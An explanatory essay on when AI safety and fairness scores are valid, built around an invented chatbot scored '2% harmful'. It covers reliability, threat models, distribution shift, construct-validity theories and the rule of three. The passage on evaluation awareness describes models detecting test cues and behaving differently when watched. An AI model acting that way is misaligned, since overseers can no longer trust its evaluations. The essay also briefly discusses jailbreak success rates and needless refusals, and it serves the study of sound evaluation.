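# Documenting the Conditions Under Which an AI Safety or Fairness Metric Is Valid

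## What a safety score leaves unsaid

An AI safety score summarises how an AI system behaved on a test. A developer or an outside evaluator gives the system a set of inputs, records the outputs, decides which of them count as harmful and reports the share. Fairness scores are produced in much the same way, but they compare groups of people. For example, a lender might publish the gap between its model's loan approval rates for men and women. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that these scores shape pre-release evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards (the summaries that developers publish alongside a model). The people who rely on the scores in these settings often did not run the test themselves.

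A metric is the rule that turns observations of a system into a number, such as the share of harmful answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a metric. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a community of researchers must adopt the combination as its shared way of comparing methods. The metric should reflect a construct, an abstract property such as safety or fairness that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from income, wealth, education or occupation. An artist with a fortune and a small salary will look poor to anyone who relies on income alone. Safety tests also need a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Language models now often do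 this job, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that adoption of such judges has outpaced the checks on them.

### An invented chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a company tests its general-purpose chatbot on 1,000 prompts. Of these, 900 are everyday requests about recipes, homework, leases and headaches, and the other 100 are hostile requests for help with things like fraud and violence. A judge marks 20 of the 1,000 answers as harmful, and the company announces that its chatbot is "2% harmful".

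| Prompts | Number | Harmful answers | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Hostile | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The 2% is calculated correctly, but it is an average of the 1% failure rate on non-hostile prompts and the 11% rate on hostile ones. The company chose the weights by making a tenth of its test hostile. If *h* is the hostile share, the overall rate is 1% × (1 − *h*) + 11% × *h*, which equals 2% only when *h* is 10%.

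### Observed, inferred, good enough

Readers may interpret "2% harmful" in three ways. They may read it as an observation that the judge marked 20 answers to these 1,000 prompts as harmful. They may also read it as an inference about other cases, for instance that about 2% of the answers customers receive will be harmful. Some readers will take it as a judgment that the chatbot is safe enough to release.

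Generalizing from a benchmark's questions even to similar ones changes the quantity being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the evaluator could have chosen many other sets of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without enough evidence to show that they differ on similar questions in general.

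Customers' prompts may not be of that kind. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why the test results alone cannot settle the matter. Many descriptions fit the same observations equally well. The chatbot's record fits "usually answers safely", but it also fits "usually answers safely when the question is short and in English" and "usually answers safely when a hostile user gives up after one try". All three descriptions fit every tested prompt but lead to different predictions about the next customer. Testing another 10,000 prompts written the same way might not show which description is right.

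Deciding whether a system is safe enough to use takes more than a count of its harmful answers. A 2% rate of harmful answers might be tolerable in a recipe helper but not on a crisis line, and at a million answers a day it means 20,000 harmful ones. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning* that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the pass mark does not fit the setting or the consequences of mistakes. According to Reynolds, a decision to authorise a system combines the evidence with values, available alternatives, professional obligations and institutional authority.

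None of this makes the company's test a bad one. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety evaluations with laboratory experiments, where a sound result often fails to support the broader claim people want to draw from it. A sound experiment can show that a drug slows two lines of cancer cells in a dish, even if the drug does nothing for a patient.

### Validity and reliability

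Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. By this definition, the same 2% can be valid for one claim and invalid for another, although theorists dispute whether validity belongs to the interpretation or to the test itself. Reliability is the narrower matter of whether repeating the test gives the same number. Jacobs and Wallach quote the questions "is it right?" for validity and "can it be repeated?" for reliability.

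*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018), an introduction from the testing organisation ETS, lists consistency across occasions, across editions of a test and across the raters who score it. The chatbot company could repeat its test by sending the same 1,000 prompts the next day (the answers will differ because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random), writing 1,000 new ones in the same way, or having another judge score the original answers. If the repeats give counts of 19, 22 and 20, the score is fairly reliable.

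A repeatable score may still be wrong. Suppose the judge never marks a mistaken medicine dose as harmful. Every repeat with that judge will land near 20 and miss the same answers. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity by the type of error involved. Random errors scatter the results and affect reliability, while systematic errors push them all in one direction and affect validity. Averaging many runs shrinks the random errors but not the systematic ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore holds that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

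A score can change even when the metric is reliable. If the company updated the chatbot between two runs, a rise from 20 to 35 may mean that the chatbot got worse.

### Four conditions behind the 2%

A score's validity conditions are the facts about the population, deployment context, threat model and construct that must hold for the score to support a stated claim. Evaluators can record them in structured forms such as datasheets, benchmark cards and evaluation cards. Campbell and Stanley applied the same idea to experiments in 1963, asking to what populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables an effect would generalise (quoted in *External Validity*, 2015). An attack on a chatbot is loosely a treatment in this sense, except that an opponent chooses it.

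The claim that about 2% of the answers customers receive will be harmful depends on all four conditions. Any one of them can fail even if the count of 20 harmful answers in 1,000 is correct.

The target population is the people, inputs or cases to which the claim applies. If only 1 customer prompt in 100 is hostile, the formula above gives 1.1%, and if half are hostile it gives 6%. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) offer a template in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. "2% harmful" gives the amount and the concept but not the instances or the population. The researchers warn in particular against using red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs, to estimate harm in typical use. In the invented example, treating the hostile prompts as typical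 would overstate everyday harm elevenfold.

The deployment context is the product, tools, settings, users and institutions in which the system works. Suppose the company tested the bare model one question at a time, but sells a product that searches the web, remembers earlier chats and holds conversations that run for hours. The test could understate the harm if the product repeats dangerous advice from a page it has just retrieved, or overstate it if an added filter stops half the harmful answers. Reynolds treats a base model, a model connected to a database and a complete application as different objects, even if they share a product name. Before anyone applies a result from one setting to another, Reynolds asks that the two match on five points: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The period is easy to forget, but a count from March describes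 only the version that ran that month.

A threat model describes who might attack or misuse the system, and with what aims, access and effort. For jailbreaking, which means coaxing a model past its restrictions, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls for a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. Suppose the company sent each of the 100 hostile prompts once, and each prompt had a different goal. The attack success rate, the share of goals for which the judge counted an attempt as successful, is then 11%. Real attackers can try again. If every goal has an 11% chance of success on each independent try, ten tries per goal will succeed at least once for about 69% of goals (1 − 0.89¹⁰). If instead 11 goals always succeed and the other 89 never do, ten tries still give 11%. The company's count is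 consistent with both cases, and an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal may succeed on more goals than in either.

The score also depends on how the construct, safety, is defined. If the judge counted only help with crime and violence, the 20 harmful answers would not include disastrous legal advice given to a tenant or the wrong dose given to a parent for a child. A broader definition might add 30 answers and raise the score from 2% to 5%, with no change in the chatbot. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because prompts stand in for the idea of safety, and then outputs and numbers stand in for the prompts. Each replacement can lose part of what safety means. For example, a chatbot that refused every request would score 0% harmful, but few customers would call it a safe source of medical information.

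Fairness raises a deeper problem because people disagree about what the word should mean. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct, meaning that it can be understood in several ways, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. The chatbot might give harmful answers to 1% of everyday prompts from each of two language communities but refuse legitimate questions from one twice as often as from the other. It would then treat the communities equally if fairness means equal rates of harmful answers, but not if it means equal rates of wrongful refusals. The company's choice between these definitions is a question of values that more measurement can't settle.

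### When the cases change

A score can also fail because the cases a system encounters in use differ from the cases tested, which researchers call distribution shift. A result's external validity is how far it holds outside the setting that produced it. There are several kinds of distribution shift, and they need different fixes.

Sometimes the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its outcome does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this covariate shift. In flu season, for example, the chatbot gets more questions about medicines but handles each kind of question as it did before. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) treats ordinary drift in what people type after a model's release as covariate shift. The company can correct for such a shift by reweighting its test results. If logs show that 3%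 of real prompts are hostile, it can weight its 1% and 11% rates by 97% and 3% to get 1.3%. Reweighting works only if every kind of case in the new setting had some chance of appearing in the old one, a condition that the textbook's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* states for training data. A test made up entirely of typed English prompts therefore can't provide a rate for phone calls in Portuguese.

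A change in base rates, usually called label shift, makes outcomes more or less common while the cases within each outcome look the same as before, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms do not change. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls this prior probability shift. Suppose the invented company adds a detector for hostile prompts. On the test set, it catches 90 of the 100 hostile prompts and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 everyday ones, so two-thirds of its flags are right. After launch, only 1 prompt in 100 is hostile. The detector still tells the two kinds apart as well as it did before, but out of every 1,000 prompts it now catches 9 of the 10 hostile ones and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 others, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

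The relation between input and outcome can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, a customer asks about a common painkiller in spring and gets a harmless answer. In summer a regulator withdraws the drug, and the same answer to the same question becomes dangerous. Reweighting the old results doesn't help because the old labels are now wrong. When the change is drastic, according to the textbook, there is little alternative to collecting new labels and starting again.

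Attackers who adapt are harder to plan for because they change their behavior in response to the system. The textbook describes a hypothetical lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in trainers default. Once the lender acts on this, all the applicants wear Oxfords, but they are no more creditworthy than before. Similarly, if the chatbot company blocks the 11 hostile prompts that worked, users can reword them. Attackers search for a system's weak points, which seasonal drift may miss by chance, so the average over a fixed list of hostile prompts is a poor guide to what a determined person will achieve.

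Finally, the model may behave differently when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is testing it. Safety benchmarks assume that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in deployment, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption fails if a model detects the cues of a test and adapts. The type of shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input includes every cue that reaches the model, such as tidy formatting or an implausible scenario, the inputs have changed, but if it is only the customer's question, the relation between question and answer has changed. Under either definition, more prompts in the test's own format cannot reveal the difference between test and deployment behaviour, because each of them carries the cue.

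## Theories of validity and what they require to be stated

An evaluator can use the four conditions to identify where a score may stop applying, but not to show that "2% harmful" measures harmfulness in the first place. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They still disagree about what makes a test valid, and their disagreement affects what the documentation must include, because each theory requires different facts.

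### A network of expected relations

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test developers should investigate before publishing a psychological test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the committee's chief innovation, construct validation. Some tests are easy to check in principle. An employer can compare applicants' scores with their later work, and a teacher can draw a spelling test from the list of words pupils should know. Construct validation is for cases in which no outside measure or list of items fully defines the quality being tested. Harmfulness seems to be such a quality, since few customers would accept a company defining it as whatever its judge marks harmful.

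According to Cronbach and Meehl, saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network. The laws, which may be statistical, link constructs to one another and to things people can observe. At least some of the laws have to involve observations, or no result could count against the theory.

Their example is a hypothetical test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, they can stop there. But if the tester says the test measures proneness to anxiety, ambition becomes a rival explanation, since ambitious students may also sweat at bad news. More evidence can separate the two explanations. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual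 efficiency under electric shocks and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety much better than academic ambition.

A safety score would need a network of the same kind. The chatbot company might predict that the harmful share will rise if engineers undo the model's safety training and stay the same if someone rewrites the prompts in British spelling. A harder test is whether coaching improves more than the score, a distinction Cronbach and Meehl take from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves pupils' thinking at school as well as their marks on an intelligence test, the test is responding to the right thing, but if it improves only the marks, the test has poor validity. A company that trains its chatbot on prompts resembling the benchmark can likewise check whether the chatbot's conversations with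 customers improve along with its test results.

Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. Similarly, suppose a safety benchmark's scores across many models correlate 0.80 with general ability. If safety is defined as independent of ability, at most 36% of the reliable variation could reflect safety. This limit would not apply if the definition of safety included competence, for instance in giving medical doses.

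Cronbach and Meehl asked test authors to report the interpretation they propose, how well they think the evidence supports it, and the evidence and reasoning behind that opinion. They also asked authors to mark their speculations as such and list the alternative explanations they rejected. Readers with a different theory can then reject the validation. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. Two people who disagree about whether a needless refusal is a harm will disagree about a chatbot's score for the same reason.

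Failed predictions are harder to document because the fault may lie in the test, the theory, or the design of the study. If complaints do not rise with the harmful share, the judge may be marking the wrong answers, or customers may rarely notice bad advice. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise the theory, but only if they then test the revision on new data. They also wanted authors to report negative evidence about a published test as a warning to stop using it.

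Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow the advice to quantify construct validity with networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI evaluators who adopt this method would be using one that psychologists have found hard to practise.

### An argument for an interpretation and a use

Early definitions tied validity to the test. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes one from 1937, which equates validity with a test's correlation with some other objective measure of the same thing. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick instead defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Because this definition includes actions, the consequences of using a test bear on its validity, a position theorists still debate. Michael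 Kane later refined the approach. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, explains that Messick and Kane shifted the question from whether a test truly captures a construct to which evidence and assumptions connect a score to a particular interpretation and use.

For the chatbot company, such an argument would have four steps and be no stronger than the weakest of them. The judge has to have marked the 1,000 answers correctly. The rate has to hold for other prompts of the same kinds, which Kane calls generalization. It also has to hold for what customers type. Finally, the expected harm has to be low enough, given the alternatives, to justify a release. The company would write down each assumption with the evidence for it.

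Because the intended use is part of the validity argument, a benchmark's documentation can also state which uses are not supported. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) does this for 18 English items that test, among other things, whether a model can tell a real instruction from a quoted one. The stated use is to diagnose faulty items, unclear scoring rules, disagreement among evaluators and the behaviour of named models in controlled work. On the present evidence, the paper rules out certifying a product, ranking vendors or giving a general safety score, and treats each as a new use that needs its own support.

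A pilot shows why the restriction is sensible. A language model judge's labels matched Reynolds's own on 67% to 98% of outputs, depending on the type of label, but matched none of them on the outputs Reynolds had marked as risky. Most outputs fell into one category, so a judge's labels could match often and still miss the outputs a safety evaluator most wants to find.

The main complaint against this approach is its breadth. Freiesleben, following earlier critics, objects that when validity includes the ethics and practical results of using a test, it becomes hard to name a case in which anyone has established it. The theory gives evaluators no clear point at which to stop adding evidence to a validity argument.

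### An attribute that causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. How anyone finds this out is a separate question. For example, a bathroom scale measures weight because heavier people compress its spring further, whether or not anybody has checked the scale or decided what to do about the reading. Correlations between its readings and people's height or waist size would not explain why it works.

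Borsboom and colleagues concluded that validation research should study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. The chatbot company would therefore have to name a property of the chatbot, describe how that property leads to harmful answers and then to the judge's marks, and rule out other causes.

The 20 harmful answers might not share a single cause. The 9 to everyday prompts might come from ignorance of medicine or tenancy law, and the 11 to hostile prompts from weak resistance to manipulation. If so, "2% harmful" summarises two problems and doesn't measure a single attribute. A company that took the causal theory seriously would report the two rates separately and not suggest that their average measures "safety".

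An earlier paper by the same three researchers shows how much depends on the word "measures". Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003), in *Validity and Truth*, called a test valid for an attribute if the sentence "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true. They then tried out "IQ scores measure intelligence" under three theories of measurement:

- In fundamental measurement theory, numbers must preserve the observed relations between people. The sentence is false, because two people with different patterns of answers can receive the same IQ.
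- Classical test theory makes the sentence trivially true if intelligence just means a person's expected score on the test.
- In latent variable theory with a single dimension, the sentence is true if expected scores rise with an underlying attribute and, given that attribute, depend on nothing else.

Borsboom and colleagues found that neither logic nor evidence forced a choice among these theories, and concluded, to their surprise, that the meaning of validity rests partly on convention or values. The 2004 paper chooses by requiring that differences in the measured attribute cause differences in the scores. An evaluator using either definition has to say what "measures" means before calling a benchmark valid.

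### From a loose word to a number

Whichever theory the company prefers, it first has to say what "harmful" means. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described the steps in 2001, and Salaudeen and colleagues summarise them. The process starts with a background concept, the broad and untidy set of meanings people attach to a word. Systematization turns it into an explicit definition, the systematized concept. Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, and applying the instrument produces scores.

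In the chatbot's case, the background concept includes bad medical advice, insults, help for criminals and, for some people, preachy refusals. The company might define an answer as harmful if acting on it would expose someone to a serious risk of injury, crime or financial loss. The 1,000 prompts, the judge's instructions and the counting rule make up the instrument, and 2% is the score. For an attack test, the definition must also include a threat model, which researchers have begun to specify formally.

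Recording these steps separately helps locate a disagreement. If a critic says that insults are harmful too, the dispute is about the definition. If the critic accepts the definition but shows that the judge misses wrong doses, the company can fix the instrument.

Jacobs and Wallach applied this way of thinking to fairness. They argued that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization. For example, a lender might publish the gap between its approval rates for men and women. Fair lending can mean equal approval rates, or it can mean equal approval rates among applicants who would repay. The second is harder to measure because nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the lender publishes only the gap, readers can't tell whether it chose equal approval rates on principle or because the data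 were easier to get.

Wallach and colleagues (2025), like Chouldechova and colleagues before them, applied Adcock and Collier's steps to generative AI. As Salaudeen and colleagues report it, Wallach and colleagues criticize evaluators for treating systematization and operationalization as one step. If evaluators go from the word "harm" to a set of prompts without writing a definition, the prompts become the definition by default, and readers have nothing to check them against. Salaudeen and colleagues would also have evaluators place the definition in a network that relates it to other constructs.

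### Matching the evidence to the claim

Many people use scores from tests that they did not design and cannot change, so they must work out which claims an existing score can support. Salaudeen and colleagues built their framework around this problem. The evaluator first asks whether a claim is about a criterion, which someone can measure directly, or a construct. The evaluator then asks whether the test measured that same criterion or construct. If it did not, the evaluator asks whether the evidence directly connects what the test measured to the subject of the claim, or does so only through another construct. The framework sorts the evidence into five forms of validity.

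| Form of validity | What the evaluator asks | A question for the chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Do the prompts include the medicines and contracts that customers ask about? |
| Criterion | Does the score predict an outcome or agree with an accepted standard? | Do versions with higher scores draw more confirmed complaints? |
| Construct | Does the test capture the intended property and nothing else? | Does a low score reflect safety or just a habit of refusing? |
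| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Is the rate the same in long conversations? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Will a target of 2% push developers towards needless refusals? |

Content and external validity always need attention, but some of the other forms hold trivially when a claim is about exactly what the test measured. Claims need stronger evidence the further they go beyond the measurement.

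The main example in the framework is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The claim that it will solve other olympiad problems is about the same criterion that the test measured. To support this claim, an evaluator needs a representative set of problems and, if the conditions will differ, some evidence that the result carries over.

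Someone might also claim that the system can solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, which is a different criterion. Salaudeen and colleagues find the step reasonable because olympiad problems often draw on advanced techniques, including linear algebra. The link is plausible, but contest problems and textbook exercises differ in format and syllabus. The evaluator can easily test the link by giving several systems both kinds of problem and checking whether the olympiad scores predict the textbook scores. If they do, the evaluator can support the claim without defining mathematical reasoning.

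A claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is about a construct, and the olympiad score alone supports it much less well. The evaluator would have to show that the problems reflect the component skills of reasoning (structural validity), that the scores agree with other measures of reasoning (convergent validity), and that they do not simply track something else, such as memorised solutions (discriminant validity). Without that evidence, the claim about textbook exercises can still stand. Salaudeen and colleagues insist on this because they think critics are too quick to dismiss a benchmark entirely when it fails to measure some grand ability.

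The same steps sort the claims that people might draw from "2% harmful". The claim that the judge marked 20 of these 1,000 answers needs only an accurate record. The claim that about 2% of the answers given to customers this month would get the same mark concerns a criterion that the company can measure, by giving the same judge a random sample of real conversations. If the judge marks 26 of 2,000 sampled answers, the rate is 1.3%, and the claimed 2% looks too high, since at that rate the judge would have marked about 40.

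The claim "Few customers will come to harm" is about a different criterion, which is what happens to customers rather than how the judge marks answers. Customers may ignore a wrong dose, or follow bad advice that the judge thought harmless. The company would need complaints, interviews or some other record to show that marked answers lead to harm more often than unmarked ones.

"The chatbot is safe" is a claim about a construct. The company cannot examine its convergent or discriminant validity with one score for one chatbot, because both are examined through correlations, which require scores that vary. It would need scores for many versions or many rival products, along with separate assessments of their safety, general ability and tendency to refuse. Salaudeen and colleagues describe a similar inference, in which someone counts a model's harmful outputs in high-stakes medical scenarios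 and then calls the model trustworthy or ready for use. They recommend that everyone involved in a decision about readiness state at the start how much risk they will accept.

The framework's rule about gaps does not include a way to measure how far a claim lies from a test, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe the ratings in their own worked case as subjective. Two careful evaluators could agree on every fact about the chatbot and still disagree about whether the evidence is enough. But they would at least have a written claim to argue about, which the announcement of "2% harmful" alone does not give them.

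### Whether a document can certify a benchmark

A document attached to a benchmark can in principle certify it as valid if validity belongs to the test, but not if validity belongs to an interpretation or a use, because the benchmark's developers cannot foresee every claim that others will base on it.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one does not validate a test "but only a principle for making inferences", since the same test can support some inferences and not others. Yet they also allowed that a theory might justify some confidence in a test as a whole. For example, a well-known vocational interest questionnaire rested on the theory that young people will be satisfied in an occupation if they share the interests of those already happy in it. If thirty of its scales predicted careers as the theory implied, it would be unreasonable to give the thirty-first no credit. But one sound contrary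 result could overturn the whole theory, and Cronbach and Meehl ended by again asking for separate evidence on each type of inference.

Borsboom and colleagues accept that researchers validate interpretations, but they deny that validity must therefore be a property of interpretations. For them, a test is valid if one particular interpretation is true, namely that the test measures the attribute. A benchmark's developers could then write "this benchmark measures a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous medical advice", and the sentence would be true or false regardless of who used the score.

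Even a true certificate of this kind would have limited scope in AI. Freiesleben points out that many validity conditions depend partly on the test-taker, which is why evaluators cannot simply give language models the established intelligence tests. A model whose training data contained the questions may recall the answers, while another model has to work them out, so the same items can measure memory in one and skill in the other. Evaluation awareness adds to the problem. The certificate would have to list the models it covers, or the conditions a model must meet, and someone would have to recheck those conditions for each new release. It would also not settle whether to deploy a model.

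In practice, the dispute is narrower than it first appears. On either view, benchmark authors can document their definition, the items, the judge and the models for which they have evidence that the scores reflect the definition. Whoever makes the claim must document the population, the setting, the pass mark and the consequences of a mistake. It is reasonable to let benchmark authors certify that a test measures one named attribute in one class of models, but none of the theories supports certifying it for whatever use a buyer has in mind.

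### The case for networks, and the replies

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl offer the best foundation for benchmarks meant to measure abilities such as reasoning or moral judgment in language models. The causal theory requires these abilities to exist inside a model, which is hard to establish when the model may only behave as if it had them. The argument-based theory does not require this, but it does little to define reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl's network defines reasoning through its relations to other abilities. The network is also easier to test on models than on people, because an evaluator can give the same model any number of tasks.

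Freiesleben proposes that researchers specify the network before they write any test. They would then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, combine the results into scores for broader abilities, and check whether those scores relate to one another across models as the network predicts. Freiesleben takes an example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning correlates with working memory. A model with a very high reasoning score and a very low working memory score would conflict with the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature, but the theory might be at fault because it describes people.

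The best reply from the causal side is that relations alone cannot identify an attribute. Many traits other than intelligence correlate positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour. Safety benchmarks face the same problem. Four of them might agree closely because they all reward refusal or share a judge, and so form a consistent network without measuring safety. Freiesleben answers that any real cause would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition, and that richer networks are feasible for language models. This is true, but the four benchmarks could meet that condition without measuring safety. An experiment might reveal the problem. Engineers could make a chatbot refuse more readily without changing its medical knowledge, then see which scores change.

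Defenders of the causal theory can also look for evidence inside the models. Freiesleben considers research that traces behaviour to internal components and finds its results fragmentary and mostly narrow, covering things like addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. If researchers could trace broad dispositions, such as a readiness to help with violence, to internal components, the objection that nobody can show these attributes to exist would be much weaker.

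Proponents of the argument-based approach reply that many claims need no network. A random sample of conversations shows how many answers the judge would mark as harmful this month, however harm is defined. Salaudeen and colleagues adopt a similar view from the educational researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who hold that a score that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for that purpose even if theorists dispute the construct behind it. Freiesleben concedes that the network theory would benefit from the argument-based tradition when considering the legal or ethical implications of scores, which are usually the reason for running a safety test. The two approaches are less opposed than they look, since Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically require a network.

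Some theorists would abandon networks. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues that researchers should evaluate scientific theories by how well they explain, instead of validating constructs. For AI safety, whether a network is needed can depend on the claim. An evaluator who reports a countable outcome can do without one, but an evaluator who claims to measure safety itself needs some account of what safety is and isn't related to. Salaudeen and colleagues describe explicit networks for AI constructs as a missing piece, so evaluators have no ready-made account to use.

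Conceptual analysis can show that a claim does not follow from a score, but the claim may still be true. Batalis gives the example of a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols. It does not follow that the model could help someone rescue a failed experiment, but the two abilities may overlap. Reasoning about definitions cannot establish how much they overlap, or how often and how badly real scores mislead people. The anxiety correlations and the chatbot's 20 harmful answers are invented examples of how a gap between a score and a claim could arise. In a real benchmark, the gap might be too small to matter or large enough to reverse a decision. To find out, researchers have to count validity failures across many benchmarks, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and compare the scores with what happens in use.

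## Mathematical limits on what a test score can establish

Arithmetic limits what a test score can support, even before anyone repeats the test or compares its results with events in the world. A test with no failures provides little information about rare harms, and a score from one population carries over to another only under conditions that an evaluator can write down in advance. AI evaluations are more likely to go wrong in the assumptions behind the mathematics than in the mathematics itself, which is old and uncontroversial.

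### A test with no failures

Suppose the chatbot company retrains its model, reruns the 1,000 prompts and finds no harmful answers. The true harm rate could still be above zero. A chatbot that answers 1 prompt in 1,000 harmfully would pass this test about 37% of the time.

Suppose a model gives safe answers to all *n* prompts in a test. If *p* is the chance of a harmful answer to any one prompt, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper bound of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For small rates, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 1,000 prompts the bound is 0.3%, and any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that gives a million answers a day would give 3,000 harmful ones.

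James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons to apply it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, or when they have not yet had a disaster themselves. The rule works equally well for deaths per mile in self-driving cars. According to *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, it matches the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point once *n* is above 30.

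The bound assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the cases in the claim, that the answers are independent, and that the judge catches every harmful answer (real judges make mistakes, which can move a measured rate in either direction). It also applies only to the whole set of prompts. If the company's 1,000 clean prompts cover ten kinds of harm equally, the overall bound is 0.3%, but each kind has only 100 prompts, so its bound is 3%. Averaging the ten bounds would give 3% for the chatbot as a whole, which is ten times too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes more generally that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism.

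"95%" also does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. That statement needs a prior, which is a view of which rates were plausible before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 1,000 clean prompts, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.30%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives a 95% probability that it is below 0.19%.

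The paper also warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations, and *The First Positive* gives an example. A medical test had produced no false positives in 13,000 cases, so the rule of three allows a false-positive rate of up to 3 in 13,000. The disease was so rare that only 1.7% of positive results would be correct at that rate, compared with all of them at a false-positive rate of zero. The clean record therefore hardly narrowed down the chance that a patient who tested positive had the disease.

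### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same expression to ask how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Kaur works for the security firm APIsec, but the argument depends only on Hanley and Lippman-Hand's bound and a standard likelihood ratio, not on the firm's data. Kaur claims no mathematical novelty.

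Let *p*₁ be the harm rate if the model's risk is elevated and *p*₀ the rate if its risk is acceptable. The probability that a test of *n* prompts finds no harm is (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ in the second. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ. The evaluator multiplies the odds of elevated risk by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

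AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for a clean result, meaning no failures on all 520 prompts, is 0.77. An evaluator who thought elevated risk as likely as not would lower its probability from 50% to about 44%, so the result is almost no evidence. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds tenfold, and the probability falls from 50% to about 9%. The table keeps the acceptable rate at half the elevated one.

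| Elevated harm rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts at that rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

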